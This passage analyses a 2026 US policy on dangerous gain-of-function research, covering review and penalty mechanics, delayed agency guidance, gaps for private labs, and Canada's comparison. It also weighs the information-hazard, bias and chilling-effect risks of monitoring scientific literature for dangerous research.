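Under the new American policy, the national board should finish its review within 90 days of receiving the documents, where practicable. If the first reading takes a week, contact with the authors three weeks, and the institution's assessment another month, the board's recommendation would come about five months after the alert. In the earlier example of a virology preprint, if a text monitor raised the alert on the day of posting, the recommendation would still come about four months before another group received its follow-up grant.

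However, the board reviews funding proposals, not published papers, so an alert about a paper would usually reach it only when someone applied for federal money to continue the work. If a foreign group or a private company continued the work with its own money, confidential contact would be the last step available.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The White House science office approved the U.S. Government policy on 20 July 2026, eight days before its release. It replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research and covers life-science research that receives federal money, in four categories:

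| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after independent review |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after a risk assessment |

The U.S. Government defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

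- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism;
- weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

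An experiment counts if it is meant to achieve one of these outcomes, does achieve one, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard, so an experiment could qualify because of what people could learn from its publication, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

That last condition makes the ban narrower than the seven outcomes suggest, but also harder to apply. A program can search an abstract for a change in host range, but not for consequences to society. SEJ reports that even some supporters of stricter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that other experts share ASM's worry about preparedness. ASM's Allen Segal told CIDRAP that the government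 should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

### How the review board and penalties work

Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets the definition and sign a statement of that decision. The institution certifies the application. If a project might qualify, a committee of at least five life-science experts at the institution helps analyse its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the statements and must look for dangerous projects that applicants failed to identify.

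Potentially dangerous projects then go to a single independent board for the whole government. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise must range from microbiology and medicine to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The board makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which decides. A faster review, of 30 days or less, is available only for research needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security. This speeds up approvals, but nobody can use it to stop a dangerous project sooner.

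The board may also randomly audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Even at that maximum, a scientist who made one false declaration a year would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of having none of them audited over three years.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. A scientist's violation can also count against their employer. Compliance is a condition of payment, so a false statement about it could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

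If research unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A federally funded team that got a result like the 2001 mousepox finding might now have to stop and report it, because the definition of a biological agent includes agents that harm only animals. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to penalties.

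None of these provisions requires anyone to monitor the scientific literature. The checks on applications and the random audits depend on documents that applicants submit. The planned interagency group on AI and biology comes closest to monitoring, but the policy does not specify what the group should read or what it should do with a warning. Publishers receive only suggestions, such as that editors "could consider" stricter review of some manuscripts.

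### The guidance due in November

Federal agencies had 120 days to tell research institutions how to apply the policy. The deadline was 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's approval on 20 July, or 25 November if counted from its release. No agency appears to have published its guidance by 5 December.

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. The guidance NIH published on 13 November was for a separate policy on synthetic DNA. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 must wait until the agency sets its own requirements.

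Because of the delay, institutions don't yet know exactly how agencies will apply the definitions. They have until 16 January 2027, 180 days after the policy was issued, to set up their own review committees. Until then, a monitor could send an alert to an institution that has nobody in place to receive it.

### Private laboratories

The American policy works through federal funding, so it binds only some private research. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must evaluate all its life-science research and report potentially dangerous projects once a year, even if someone else pays for them. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal funds. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation, and the question is left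 to a working group.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader biosafety policy that would cover laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. It would still not cover companies that receive no NIH money. Comments closed on 19 October.

Canada regulates work with pathogens directly rather than through research grants. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act binds both the public and private sectors, according to *A case study of regulation done well?*. All work with pathogens needs a licence, and people who work with the most dangerous ones also need a security clearance. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Publication of the Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* (2026) explains that a research organisation must have a plan for administrative oversight before it can get a licence, and the University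 of Windsor's *Dual use potential decision tree* notes that the plan must also cover risks from dual-use research.

Canada's regulator could therefore do much more with an alert about a privately funded experiment. It could compare the alert with the company's licence and oversight plan, whereas an American reviewer might have nobody to contact except the company. The Canadian agency's guideline of March 2026 also helps laboratories identify and reduce dual-use risks.

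### Research on AI

Canada's guideline touches on the risks of artificial intelligence, but a licence to handle pathogens gives the regulator little power over someone who designs a genome on a computer and never makes it. The American policy also does not regulate most purely computational biology. In both countries, it is more practical to check a design when someone tries to turn it into physical DNA.

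Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June calling on lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Under NIH's November guidance, by 13 July 2027 federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with the new screening policy. A similar rule for desktop DNA-making machines follows in October. These rules apply only to buyers with federal money.

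These policies do not cover AI research outside biology, so they would not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the weaknesses in cryptography that the companies announced in December 2026. A reviewer who received an alert about such work could contact the company or a government security agency, but would have no power under these policies to demand an answer.

### A list of dangers is itself dangerous

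Monitoring can also do harm if its results are public. The JRC publishes its weak signals in online dashboards, which is useful for ordinary technologies. A similar dashboard of dangerous research would help people who want to cause harm choose which papers to read first, because experts would already have filtered out the unpromising ones.

Although every paper on such a list is already public, publishing the list would save an attacker the work of searching millions of papers, just as the monitor is meant to do for experts. The more detailed the list, the greater the harm. WHO was able to publish its 15 priorities because a broad subject area gives far less help than the title of an enabling paper and a note on how to combine it with another.

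The obvious remedy is to let only approved reviewers see the alerts and to record who opens each one. But a short, expertly filtered list is a better target for a thief than the scientific literature as a whole, and outsiders could not check whether the alerts are any good. A possible compromise is to follow the American review board, which must publish a yearly account of its recommendations without sensitive details. A monitor's operators could likewise publish how many alerts they sent, how many the reviewers dismissed and how long each step took.

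### Forecasts about named scientists

The nuclear forecasts by Horawalavithana and colleagues were about individuals, including whom they would work with next. A wrong forecast about a person could damage their career. American funders already have to check the names and affiliations of a project's key staff to make sure no person or institution of concern will take part in research abroad. If a program wrongly linked a scientist to a listed institution, the scientist could lose a grant or a collaborator.

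Such errors would affect some groups more than others. The nuclear model did worst on collaborations from China, perhaps partly because of similar names. Suppose a program examines 10,000 harmless scientists from each of two countries, and wrongly flags 1% from one and 3% from the other because it confuses their names. That would be 100 people from the first country and 300 from the second. An official who saw only the totals might conclude that the second country was three times as dangerous and watch its scientists more closely, which would produce still more flags.

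Alerts about topics avoid much of this. The first person to read an alert can judge whether an experiment is dangerous without knowing the authors' names or nationalities, so the program can hide them until someone decides to make contact. This protects people least when a topic is small. If only three laboratories do the work, a specialist will recognise them. Hiding identities also doesn't suit nuclear inspectors, who need to know which laboratory is doing undeclared research, but they can ask a state about a laboratory without predicting what any particular person will do.

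### Driving research out of sight

Scientists who fear being flagged can reword their abstracts, delay their preprints, look for private money or drop the subject. Some of this would be welcome, because a policy on dangerous research should discourage dangerous experiments. But it would be a loss if people with harmless projects did the same, as they reasonably might after NIH's long suspension of some 40 awards.

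Under the American penalties, a scientist who fails to recognise a dangerous result can lose five years of funding. This gives scientists a strong reason to look for such results, but also a reason to avoid any field in which they might appear. The penalties also make confidential contact delicate. Once federally funded scientists accept that their research may meet the definition, they have 24 hours to report it, so an informal question can become an official case within a day. Reviewers should therefore finish their own reading before they approach anyone.

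Authors should also have a right of response. They could see the reason for the alert and have, say, two weeks to answer before it went to their funder, unless the danger was urgent. If reviewers then dismissed the alert, they would record the dismissal so that the same paper did not raise suspicion again the next year. The American policy lets the board ask an applicant's institution for more information, but it describes no right of response or appeal.

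Finally, independent auditors could use random samples of papers to compare error rates between countries and fields, and check whether authors in heavily flagged subjects had begun to post fewer preprints. They should also ask the reviewers which of the genuine concerns they had first learned about from the alerts. If there were none after several years, the monitor would have exposed scientists to these risks without benefit, and its funders should close it.
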